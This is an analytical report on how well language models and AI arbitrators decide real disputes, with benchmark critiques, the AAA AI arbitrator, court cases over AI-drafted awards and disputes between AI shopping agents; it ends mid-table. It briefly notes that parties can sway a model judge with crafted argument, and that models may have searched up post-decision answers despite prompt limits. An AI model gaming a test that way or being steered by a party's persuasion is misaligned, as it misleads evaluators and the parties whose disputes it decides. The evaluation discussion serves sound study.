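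The American Arbitration Association also argues, in *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, that its system helps parties feel heard by restating their claims accurately. An accurate summary is useful and may well reassure people, but a system could summarise an argument perfectly and then ignore it in the decision. A tester could check for this by removing a party's strongest argument from the file and seeing whether the decision changes.

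A good procedure is also not enough to make a system legitimate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes between the legitimacy of a system's outcomes, its procedure and its structure, which includes who sets its objectives. A marketplace might give a buyer a quick hearing, a clear explanation and a correct reading of the rules, but still be the only one that decides those rules. The fairness ratings in these experiments mostly concern procedure, so a high score would not show that the rules are fair.

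Experiments could measure deserved trust directly by using cases with known answers. Suppose researchers show people decisions against them, nine-tenths of which are correct, and count how many they accept:

| | Accept correct decisions | Accept wrong decisions | Accept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Explanation A | 75% | 65% | 74% |
| Explanation B | 75% | 30% | 70.5% |

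With explanation A, the buyer of the cracked lamp might read that an advanced system carefully considered all the evidence. Explanation B might list the four photographs the system relied on, so that a buyer who had sent five could see that one was missing. B is better, because it persuades just as many people to accept correct decisions and helps far more of them to notice wrong ones. A survey of overall acceptance would still favour A, because it would also count the people who accepted wrong decisions.

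## How accurately do language models decide real disputes?

Real disputes have no answer key, so researchers usually test a model by counting how often it picks the side that a judge, jury or reviewer picked. How good a score is depends on how often each side wins. If sellers win 60 percent of disputes, a program that always finds for the seller scores 60 percent, so a useful model has to score higher than that.

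### Predicting eBay's decisions from account data

Before language models could read a whole case file, Tsurel, Doron and colleagues trained classifiers on 72,023 eBay disputes from 2010 to 2019 (*E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction*, 2020). They used only cases that an arbitrator had decided for one side, leaving out settlements and defaults. Sellers won 59.6 percent of these cases. The best classifier picked the winner 86 percent of the time, using 937 facts about the claim, the sale, the two users and their messages.

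Using the messages alone, the classifier predicted only 67 percent of decisions correctly. The strongest single predictor was which side had first asked eBay to step in. The seller's country and the date the seller last updated their account details also helped predict the outcome. None of these is a reason to decide for either side. A classifier can predict decisions well from such clues, but it may decide against a seller with a good case because that seller resembles those who usually lose.

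The classifier did worse on the disputes people fought hardest over. It was right in 96 percent of cases with no appeal, 88 percent with one and 80 percent with two. (Those figures imply an overall accuracy of at least 92 percent, so they do not fit the reported 86.)

Arbitrators could also use evidence from outside the dispute. In one case, a buyer said that a phone box had arrived empty and sent pictures. The arbitrator found eight similar claims by the same buyer and ruled for the seller. A language model given only the messages and pictures would not have had access to those earlier claims.

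### Six thousand disputes over second-hand goods

VerdictBench, the set of test cases introduced in *CyberJurors*, contains 6,000 disputes from a second-hand marketplace, collected between May and December 2025. The average case includes messages, 14 images and about one video. Seventeen human jurors had voted on each case, and sellers won 62.6 percent of the cases.

The researchers tried 14 single models on 2,005 of the cases. Only two beat the baseline, which was 62.7 percent on this subset. Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.5 percent, and GPT-5.2 Chat, which received the text but not the images, scored 63.4 percent. Leads that small could be due to chance. The researchers' own system, which simulates a jury of 17 with language models, scored 72.9 percent.

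These totals hide large differences in whom the models favoured. The paper's other averages imply the following split:

| | All cases | Cases the seller won | Cases the buyer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "seller" | 62.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 53% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 63.4% | 48% | 90% |
| AgentCourt (an earlier court simulator) | 66.7% | 76% | 52% |
| Simulated jury | 72.9% | 81% | 58% |

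Gemini 3 Pro averaged 67 percent over the last two columns, compared with 50 percent for a program that ignored the evidence, so it did make some use of the files. But it found for buyers far too often, probably because the single models received a bare prompt without the marketplace's rules. On this site, some wear is normal, and a buyer who saw the flaws before paying usually cannot return the item. A model that applied the standards of an ordinary shop would refund too many people.

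The simulated jury's results are nearly the reverse of Gemini 3 Pro's. It averages 70 percent over the two columns, just above GPT-5.2 Chat's 69. Most of its lead in the total therefore comes from siding with sellers more often, on a test where sellers usually win. That is the right approach if the aim is to match as many verdicts as possible, but buyers would lose about four in ten of the cases they had won before human jurors.

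### What rules, reasoning, discussion and precedents added

The simulated jury runs on a small, cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers built the system in steps and tested it after each step on a separate validation set of 986 cases.

| Version | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 54.2% | – |
| + the marketplace's rules | 58.8% | 4.6 |
| + reasoning in four stages | 64.1% | 5.3 |
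| + choosing which evidence to examine | 67.3% | 3.3 |
| + 17 jurors who discuss the case | 70.2% | 2.8 |
| + precedents | 72.5% | 2.3 |

In the four-stage version, the model identifies what the parties disagree about, looks for relevant clues, compares the two sides' evidence and then decides. The next version uses descriptions of the evidence to choose one piece at a time, and stops when it has enough to decide. In the dispute over the cracked lamp, it might open the photograph of the base and skip a dozen pictures of the box.

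In the discussion, 17 copies of the model with different invented personalities act as jurors. They vote, read a summary of everyone's reasons and some of the other jurors' opinions, and vote again, for up to three rounds. The precedents are short guidelines that a model wrote after reading human verdicts in other cases, so a new marketplace with no past verdicts could not use them.

Most of the improvement came from the steps that required less computation. Rules and better reasoning raised a single juror's accuracy from 54 to 67 percent. Adding sixteen more jurors and the precedents raised accuracy by another five points, but required about 17 times as much text processing. The gain from each step may depend on the order in which the researchers added them.

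### Why 17 jurors were hardly better than one

A jury of 17 should do much better than that if its members make unrelated mistakes. If each juror is right with probability p, the chance that at least nine of the 17 are right is

P = Σ C(17, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 9 to 17

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from 17. With p at 67.3 percent, P is about 93 percent. The simulated jury reached only 70.2 percent before the researchers added precedents, even though its jurors could also discuss the case.

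The formula treats every case as equally hard. Suppose instead that in 70 of every 100 cases each juror has an 85 percent chance of being right, while in the other 30 the evidence is misleading and the chance is only 26 percent. The average juror is still right 67.3 percent of the time. But the majority gets nearly all the easy cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so the jury is right about 70 percent of the time. Adding jurors would make the majority wrong even more often in the misleading cases.

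Those numbers are invented, but VerdictBench contains similar cases. In cases that human jurors had decided for the buyer by 11 votes to six, the 17 simulated jurors voting separately got only 36.8 percent right. Discussion and precedents raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points, still below half. In the Taobao simulations, larger human juries similarly did little to remove a bias that jurors shared.

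Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 between the errors of an average pair in a panel of ten model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found still more overlap among the accurate frontier judges they tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. The mistakes that more accurate models still make may therefore be harder for a second model to catch.

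A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found no meaningful gain from a panel over its best judge, though its tests covered whether one sentence follows from another, not disputes.

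### Does it help when the models talk to each other?

The best evidence on panels of models that settle questions of fact comes from a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Three models used the same search results to answer 1,189 questions from the betting site Kalshi, most of which had presumably never been disputed. Their majority vote was right 82.9 percent of the time, half a percentage point more than the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time.

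In a second set-up, the models read one another's reasoning before giving a final answer, and accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. Kota blames confident models for persuading others to drop correct answers, but the thesis's count of changed answers does not support this. The models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two correct answers out of more than 3,500 cannot explain a drop of almost seven points. The discussion set-up also used different prompts, which may have lowered accuracy before any model read another's reasoning. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against the gains from discussion in *CyberJurors*.

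Disagreement among the models was still a useful warning of possible error. When all three independently gave the same answer, they were right 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent when they split. Unanimous answers with above-median confidence were right 97.9 percent of the time and covered 47 percent of the questions. These questions seem like good candidates for automatic settlement, but Kota chose the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy, so accuracy might be lower on new ones.

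An operator who sent only split votes to a human reviewer would miss most of the errors, because the vote was unanimous on 114 of the roughly 203 questions the majority got wrong. One unanimous error concerned whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The sources indicated cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that the bill had become law, so all three models wrongly answered "No". That answer was not unreasonable given the documents they had, and a newer document would have helped more than a fourth model.

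### Polymarket: did the models look up the answer?

Scores were much higher on bets that people had actually disputed. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tested five models on 259 such bets from Polymarket, which UMA's process had settled. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's result in 232 cases, or 89.6 percent. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close behind, and GPT-4o matched 78.4 percent.

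The paper does not report how many of the 259 bets ended in "No". If 75 percent did, a model could score 75 percent by always answering "No", which would make the score of 89.6 percent less impressive.

A larger worry is that the models could search the web after the bets had closed. The researchers relied on an instruction in the prompt to limit them to information from before the final decision. News stories about the Zelenskyy suit bet, for instance, reported both the argument and the result, and a model that found one could have copied the answer. To rule this out, researchers could restrict the search tool to documents from before the vote, or ask models about live disputes and record their answers before the voting ends.

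Even a legitimate search might find clues about how people will vote rather than about the event itself. Before a vote, Polymarket may have published a clarification, large token holders may have announced their positions, and the price of "Yes" shares may have collapsed. A model could use these clues to predict the vote very accurately without assessing whether the voters were right.

The same study tested whether models could predict from a bet's rules if anyone would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 test bets had led to a dispute, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best model scored 57.0 percent. The researchers conclude that a bet's wording poorly predicts whether people will dispute it. But GPT-4o scored only 40.0 percent, too far below 50 to be chance on that many bets. Reversing all its answers would have given 60 percent, more than any of the models achieved. The rules may therefore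 contain some information about future disputes that GPT-4o interpreted backwards.

### Insurance claims and domain names

Pawar and colleagues tested three small models on 104 car insurance disputes from India's national consumer commission and 351 domain-name disputes in which the respondent had argued back. The best accuracy was 80 percent on the insurance disputes, against a baseline of 66 percent, and 73 percent on the domain-name disputes, against a baseline of 67 percent. Both results came from prompts that made the models rate each argument as strong or weak before choosing the stronger party.

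The models favoured trademark owners in the domain-name cases. With some prompts, one of them hardly ever ruled for the respondent. Even in the most balanced setting, the model correctly decided only 31 percent of the cases that respondents had won.

The models were much less useful for deciding what the winner should get. When they had to accept or reject each demand, such as the insured sum or the interest on it, their best accuracy was 63 percent in both kinds of dispute, compared with baselines of 60 percent for insurance and 58 percent for domain names. An adjudicator also has to get these decisions right, because a driver who wins the case but isn't awarded the cost of the car gains little.

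The scores may also overstate how accurately the models would decide new disputes. The three models read summaries they had produced from the written decisions, with the outcome removed, rather than the parties' original papers. A judge who has already decided against an insurer may describe its arguments briefly and unfavourably, and a summary can repeat that slant. The models may also have seen some of the domain-name decisions in training, since these date from 2021 and were publicly available.

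### When matching the judge is a mistake

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, avoided published cases partly for that reason. They gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The precedent supported the conviction in some versions and supported reversing it in others. The defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court, a difference that had no legal relevance.

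GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's attitude, while the judges gave precedent less weight and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. A test that scored the model against the judges' votes would therefore have penalized it for applying the law. Law students had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran leave open whether following precedent in this way makes the model a better or worse judge. Some people want a judge to depart from a rule that gives a bad result, but a marketplace may prefer an adjudicator that always follows the rules, particularly if the marketplace wrote them.

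Answer keys can also be wrong because of how an operator frames the question. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a Polymarket bet on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market's rules allowed only one. A model that correctly reported two winners would have disagreed with the market's official result.

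In VerdictBench, the human jurors split nine to eight in 9.1 percent of cases, so one different juror could have reversed those verdicts. The 14 volunteers who supplied the cases had voted with the final majority 80.3 percent of the time, a figure slightly inflated because their own votes counted towards the majority. The simulated jury agreed with the majority 72.9 percent of the time, about seven points less than the volunteers. Its agreement rose to 87.9 percent in cases where it voted unanimously for one side, which the paper presents as better than the human average. But the human average includes the hard cases too, so a fair comparison would need the volunteers' record on the cases where the simulated jury was unanimous.

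### Would the answer change on another day?

The same model can rule differently when asked again, which matters to the party that loses. In the Polymarket study, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96.1 percent of the bets, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so for 87.6 percent. GPT-4o did so for only 64.1 percent, so its ruling in about one dispute in three could change from one run to the next.

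In *CyberJurors*, researchers ran each system five times on the same 100 cases and found no significant change in accuracy between runs. This is more reassuring for the operator than for the parties, because a model could get 70 cases right in one run and a partly different 70 in the next without any change in accuracy.

Human jurors did not side noticeably more often with the party that sent more submissions, longer texts or more pictures. The models may have been influenced by volume, since they leaned towards buyers, who sent more than twice as many pieces of evidence as sellers. But the missing rules could explain that lean equally well. Researchers could test whether volume matters by cutting repetitive material from the longer file and checking whether the verdict changes.

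The example prompt from Pawar and colleagues always put the insurance company's arguments before the customer's, and the domain-name version put the complainant's before the respondent's. This order may contribute to the lean towards complainants, and running every case twice with the sides swapped would show whether it does. Neither their study nor *CyberJurors* reports such a test.

A party can also manipulate a model judge through the text it writes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how far argument alone can sway such a judge.

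### Newer results from Amazon

The models in these studies are no longer the best available. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the strongest when the VerdictBench researchers tested them, but developers have since released much more capable ones. Newer models should be better at reading photographs and long files, but they would still need to be told the marketplace's rules and could still make the same mistakes as one another.

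How a system uses a model can matter as much as the model. The highest score comes from a system at Amazon that runs on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than several that did poorly on VerdictBench. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes how the system handles appeals from sellers whom Amazon has penalised. After one employee has rejected an appeal, a more senior reviewer looks at it again, and the system tries to predict the senior reviewer's decision. It lists the checks that reviewers made in similar past cases, such as comparing an invoice with a supplier register, and looks for evidence to support each one. If essential information is missing, it asks for it instead of guessing.

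The system went into use on 17 January 2026. In its first 136 cases, it made the same decision as the senior reviewer 132 times, or 97.1 percent (the paper's abstract gives 96.3). Rejecting every appeal would have matched the reviewer 64 percent of the time. In three of the four mismatches, the system asked for more information, while the reviewer, who had internal tools the system lacked, upheld the penalty. In the fourth, the system would have kept out a seller whom the reviewer reinstated. The system never reinstated a seller whom the reviewer kept out.

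This result is much better than any on VerdictBench, but the task is narrower. The dispute is between a seller and Amazon, which wrote the rules and employs the reviewers, and an invoice can often settle it. Nobody has to decide, for example, whether a buyer or a courier cracked a lamp. If the reviewers could see the system's answer before they decided, some of the agreement may also come from reviewers following it.

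It is harder to tell which parts of the design improved accuracy. In tests before launch, the model alone scored 70.8 percent, the option to ask for more information raised this to 87.5, and the full system reached 95.8. The test set had only 27 cases, though, and those three percentages fit 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24. Giving the model similar past cases as plain text appeared to lower its accuracy from 70.8 to 63.0 percent, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that unstructured precedents distract the model. But 63.0 percent is 17 out of 27, so the model may have got 17 cases right both times, with the total rising from 24 to 27.

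## What has happened where AI drafts arbitration awards?

The American Arbitration Association has offered its AI arbitrator for construction disputes since 3 November 2025. Lawyers have written a good deal about its procedure, but outsiders know little about its decisions. In two other arbitrations, the losing sides went to court because they believed the human arbitrator had used AI without telling them. A Quebec judge agreed in one case and set the award aside.

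### From upload to signature

Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for plastering a block of flats. The main contractor replies that some of the work was defective and that it never ordered $5,000 worth of extras. The AI arbitrator takes only low-value disputes like this one, with two parties and no live witnesses.

Both companies have to agree to use the system. If either refuses, a human arbitrator handles the case as usual. If both agree, they upload their contract, invoices, emails and photographs. The system extracts each side's claims and arranges the material into a single account of the case, as Gorer (2026) explains in *AI Arbitration*. It also proposes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for the parties to review.

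The parties then check the summary. If it omits an email in which the site manager ordered the extra plastering, the subcontractor can point this out. According to Quinn Emanuel, the human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments before confirming the structure of the award. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which might order the contractor to pay $31,000. The human arbitrator can revise or reject the draft, and signs the final version.

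The parties' check of the summary should catch missing or garbled evidence. But they don't check the draft award, so only the human arbitrator can correct a mistake in how the system weighs the email against the contract or adds up the damages.

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on past construction awards. The law firm Akin Gump gives the number as more than 1,500 in *International Arbitration* (2026), while two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) say about 1,400. Gorer warns that if those awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, the drafts may too. A reviewer who has spent years deciding the same kind of case may share those preferences and not notice the problem.

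The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one party's submission alone. According to Quinn Emanuel, the simulator uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator. A subcontractor could use it to check whether a claim is weak before paying to file it. But unless the association limits repeated use, a company that arbitrates often could test different versions of its argument, and its opponent and the human arbitrator would see only the version that did best.

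### Where the savings figures come from

A one-page description from AAA-ICDR (2025) advertises cost savings of 35 percent or more in documents-only construction cases. The association also puts the time savings at 20 to 25 percent. It is unclear how far these figures are based on measurements. Akin Gump and Faegre Drinker attribute them to trials or early testing, while the Law360 article calls them expected savings.

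A second estimate of the time saved is much larger. The association projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent. A cut of 20 to 25 percent would leave it at roughly 45 to 60 days. The Law360 article describes the 20 to 25 percent figure as a starting point, so the association may expect the system to get faster, in which case the larger figure is a forecast.

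If the trials used old case files, they could measure how quickly the system produces a draft, but not how long real parties take to argue over a summary or how much it costs when the loser goes to court.

None of these accounts reports how many cases the AI arbitrator has decided, how often human arbitrators changed its drafts, or whether anyone has challenged an award, and there seem to be no public figures. In March 2026, Quinn Emanuel reported that the system had yet to issue an award, while Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) described it as processing its first official case. Both reports could be true, but Trend Hunter used AI to help write its article and gave no details of the case.

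The savings also depend on how the human arbitrator works. Suppose a small case normally takes an arbitrator ten hours: five to read the file, one to reach a decision and four to write the award. If the AI drafts the award and the arbitrator spends an hour correcting it, the case takes seven hours, a saving of 30 percent. If the arbitrator also relies on the summary and reads the file for only two hours, the case takes four hours, a saving of 60 percent. These hours are invented, but they show why a large saving is not purely good news, since the main way to save more time once the AI has done the writing is to read less of the file.

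### A Quebec arbitrator cites five sources that do not exist

The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from a case that did not involve the association's system, the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman, a Montreal care provider, sought about C$1.2 million from the public health authority for a period when it said it had beds available but received no payment. Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to submit a written notice of disagreement. The authority refused to pay in November 2021, and the notice arrived in August 2024.

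The two sides had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. The arbitrator heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim the next month because the notice was late. Osman and its trade association asked the court to annul the award, arguing that the 90-day limit was illegal and that the arbitrator had handed part of his decision to a generative AI tool.

The first argument failed, since a Quebec court cannot annul an award merely because the arbitrator misread the law. In any case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar deadline, which required a building contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

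For the second, the judge, Martin Sheehan, went through the sources that the arbitrator had cited for his own legal reasoning:

- Nobody could find the one academic article.
- Three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases.
- Quebec's legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that an arbitration award about a 30-day deadline did not exist either. A real decision had a similar number, but its deadline came from the Labour Code, whereas the arbitrator had cited a deadline in a contract.

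The arbitrator had relied on no other sources. The remaining citations were in summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. On 22 April 2026, Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

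More than eight months after the award, the parties were back at the start, and nobody had yet ruled on whether Osman should get the money.

### Why the judge cared who wrote the reasons

A Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, but the use of AI is not in itself a ground for annulment. Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, which stops outsiders from influencing the result. They may use research assistants, clerks and translators, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons.

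Sheehan also relied on the Court of Appeal's observation that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. On this view, writing the reasons is part of deciding, so an arbitrator who chooses the winner and then has a chatbot write the justification may not discover that his choice was wrong.

The fake sources are strong evidence that nobody checked the citations, and good evidence that a language model wrote at least part of the award. But they don't show whether the arbitrator or the model chose the winner, because the arbitrator may have decided at the hearing and used the model only to write up his decision. Sheehan had no expert evidence on the point, and civil cases require only that something be more likely than not.

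His finding that the breach probably affected the result is also open to question. He reasoned that a party could fairly believe the arbitrator would have reconsidered after checking his sources. But a proper search might have led the arbitrator to the Court of Appeal's ruling on the 120-day deadline, and so to the same result with better support. The outcome was not certain, though, because another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently.

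The accuracy tests in the previous section could not have detected this problem, because this arbitrator may well have picked the right side.

Sheehan left open the possibility that an award could survive if the arbitrator had used AI only a little, or on a less important issue. The health authority had also cited rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. The government says Chinook contains no AI, and those complaints failed because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. A good record of the arbitrator's own work could similarly help to defend an award that AI helped to draft.

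### LaPaglia v. Valve: the court never reached the question

The American case is better known but has resolved much less. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the video game marketplace Steam. The American Arbitration Association administered the case, but the arbitrator was human, and the association had not yet launched its AI arbitrator. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award, partly because he believed the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case.

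His evidence was thinner than Osman's. He pointed to statements he said were untrue or absent from the record, including an unsourced remark about the gaming platform Roblox. He also noted that the arbitrator had issued a 29-page award only 15 days after the final brief, over the Christmas holidays, even though the hearing had lasted ten days. He had also asked ChatGPT, which said AI had probably written the award. The law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) called the claim "iffy" partly because it relied on that answer. A chatbot's guess about who wrote a text is poor evidence, unlike a citation to a nonexistent case, which anyone with a legal database can check.

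In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. The dispute raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 otherwise required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The judge therefore did not rule on the AI allegations, as LexisNexis's *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) notes. As of June 2026, Law360's case page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), listed nothing after the dismissal.

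Even a stronger case might have failed. American courts can annul an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded the powers the parties gave, but the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a made-up citation alone would be enough for annulment.

The two cases also suggest that most of the arbitrators courts catch will be careless ones. An arbitrator who adopted a model's conclusion but replaced its fake citations with real ones would leave little trace, and arbitration is usually confidential. A small number of successful challenges is therefore very weak evidence of how often arbitrators let AI decide.

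### Does it help if the parties agree to AI?

Sheehan's reasoning started from the parties' agreement to have a human arbitrator. But users of the association's system know in advance that software will draft the award. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the judgment, concludes that parties who choose AI in this way would have very little scope to have the award annulled.

The parties' consent may give an award less protection abroad. Under the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign awards, a losing company could argue that an AI-drafted award was not "made by arbitrators", or that it violates the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect. Akin Gump thinks a human arbitrator's signature reduces this risk but may not remove it.

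California has gone further than the Quebec court. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed SB 574, which prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the legislature's summary, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. The summary mentions no exception for parties who consent. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

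The law firm Reed Smith (2026) wrote that an earlier version of the proposal would prevent arbitrations based in California from using the association's system, and Daily Journal expected the proposal to make the system "virtually unusable" there. The association could reply that a draft is not a decision because a human arbitrator remains responsible for the award, but that will be difficult to argue about software that weighs the evidence, applies the law and proposes who should win. Opponents may have a better chance of challenging the law itself, since Horton thinks a categorical ban could conflict with federal arbitration law.

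Consent will also mean less if the system spreads. The association expects it to handle consumer and employment cases eventually, according to Bloomberg Government. A plasterer and a building firm can each refuse the AI arbitrator when a dispute arises, but a customer may have accepted it months earlier in a company's standard terms.

### Does a human signature make an award more accurate?

The association relies on its human arbitrators to catch the system's mistakes. Under its guidance, arbitrators who use AI should exercise independent judgement, check the output against trusted sources and disclose the tools they used. These rules are sensible, but a human also signed the Quebec award, so a human signature doesn't guarantee that mistakes have been caught.

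Its errors were among the easiest to find, since looking up each reference in a database would have exposed them. Lawyers and judges have made similar mistakes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, *SB 574* (2026), described "a steady stream" of cases in which they had carelessly relied on faulty AI output. These cases show that professionals don't always check AI output, even when it is their duty. They don't show how often checking fails, because nobody hears about the AI drafts that people corrected in time. The association's arbitrators may also do better, since they know that software wrote the draft and have been trained to review it.

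Software can catch fake citations automatically, but it is harder to catch a draft that quotes a real contract clause and misreads it. Gorer warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong, but does not cite a particular study. The Court of Appeal's remark about writing reasons suggests another way that errors could get past even a diligent reviewer. An arbitrator who has to write the paragraph about the extra plastering must explain why the site manager's email counts as an order, and may notice in the process that the contract required a signed form. Someone who only reads a fluent paragraph on the same point may never think to ask whether the email counts.

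Publishing how often arbitrators change the drafts would help less than one might expect. Let e be the share of drafts that reach the wrong result, d the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. Then

error rate of signed awards = e · (1 − d) + (1 − e) · s

Suppose the system drafts 1,000 awards and gets 100 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Results changed | Wrong awards signed |
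|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Skims the draft | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Careful | 80 | 9 | 89 | 29 |
| Confident but often mistaken | 40 | 54 | 94 | 114 |

The last two reviewers change almost the same number of results, but one removes most of the errors and the other leaves the parties worse off than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. A low number of changes is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a very accurate system or from a reviewer who signs every draft without checking it. The parties may not notice the difference either, since even a token review can make a decision seem fair.

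To find out what the signature adds, the association could give the same closed files to two groups of arbitrators. One group would receive AI drafts, some with deliberate errors in the reasoning or the sums, and the other would write its own awards. A panel could then assess both sets without knowing which was which. The comparison might favour the AI drafts, since arbitrators working alone make mistakes too. If the unreviewed drafts were more accurate than the awards arbitrators wrote themselves, the signature would still identify someone responsible for the result, but accuracy would be a weak reason to require it.

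A simpler precaution is for arbitrators to read the file and write down a provisional result, with brief reasons, before they open the draft. They could then compare the draft with their own conclusion. But they would have to do all the reading first, which would use up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

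## What changes when the disputing parties are AI agents?

The disputes described so far had people or companies on both sides, even when software helped decide them. An AI agent can now choose a lamp, pay for it and argue about a refund with the seller's AI agent. There appear to be no public data on how such disputes end. The evidence consists of payment rules, the terms of new services, and experiments in which agents bargained or competed but nobody ruled on their conflicts.

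### One owner or two

If a retailer's purchasing agent tries to order 500 lamps and the retailer's budget agent blocks the order, the retailer can read both logs, rewrite either agent's instructions or ask a manager to decide. The retailer does not need a neutral adjudicator because any loss stays within the company.

When two agents act for different owners, even if they are copies of the same model, one owner's gain can be the other's loss, and neither owner can inspect the other's agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations agree in advance on how to resolve disputes between their agents. Otherwise, each organisation can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and nobody repairs the damage.

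### A lamp that cannot go back

An owner tells a shopping agent to buy a desk lamp for under $60 that will arrive by Friday. The agent pays $50 by card for a clearance lamp marked "final sale". The owner says they never authorised a lamp they couldn't return. The shopping agent asks for a refund, and the seller's agent refuses because the lamp was listed as final sale.

Under American law, the agent probably had authority to buy the lamp. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, the rules for debit cards and bank transfers presume that a payment is authorised if the consumer gave the agent the means to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Under the credit card rules, authorisation depends on whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which it arguably did here. Credit card customers can also dispute charges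 for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This lamp came on time and matched its listing, but Goodwin points out that an unhappy customer has a reason to dispute the charge on those grounds anyway.

These rules treat a payment as either authorised or not. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The owner authorised the agent but would never have approved that purchase.

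The first evidence in such a dispute is the owner's instruction, which Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records in signed "mandates". An owner who is present approves a specific shopping cart; otherwise, the mandate sets the limits within which the agent may buy. A digital signature can prove that nobody altered the instruction afterwards, but it cannot settle what the owner would have wanted on a point the instruction leaves out. For example, "a desk lamp under $60 by Friday" does not cover returns.

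The adjudicator also needs to know what the agent saw. Visa requires an order confirmation to remain available for 120 days, but TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* observes that such records do not preserve the agent's reasons for its choice. A log of those reasons would be useful, though the company that runs the agent usually controls it and may have money at stake. A signed, dated copy of the listing as the seller's system sent it would be stronger evidence, and would show whether the words "final sale" were there when the agent paid.

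Most versions of this dispute become fairly easy to decide with both records. The middle column below is a suggestion, and the last column roughly shows what card rules would produce.

| What the records show | Who should bear the $50 loss | Who probably would |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asked for returnable items only, and the listing stated "final sale" | The agent's provider | The owner or the seller |
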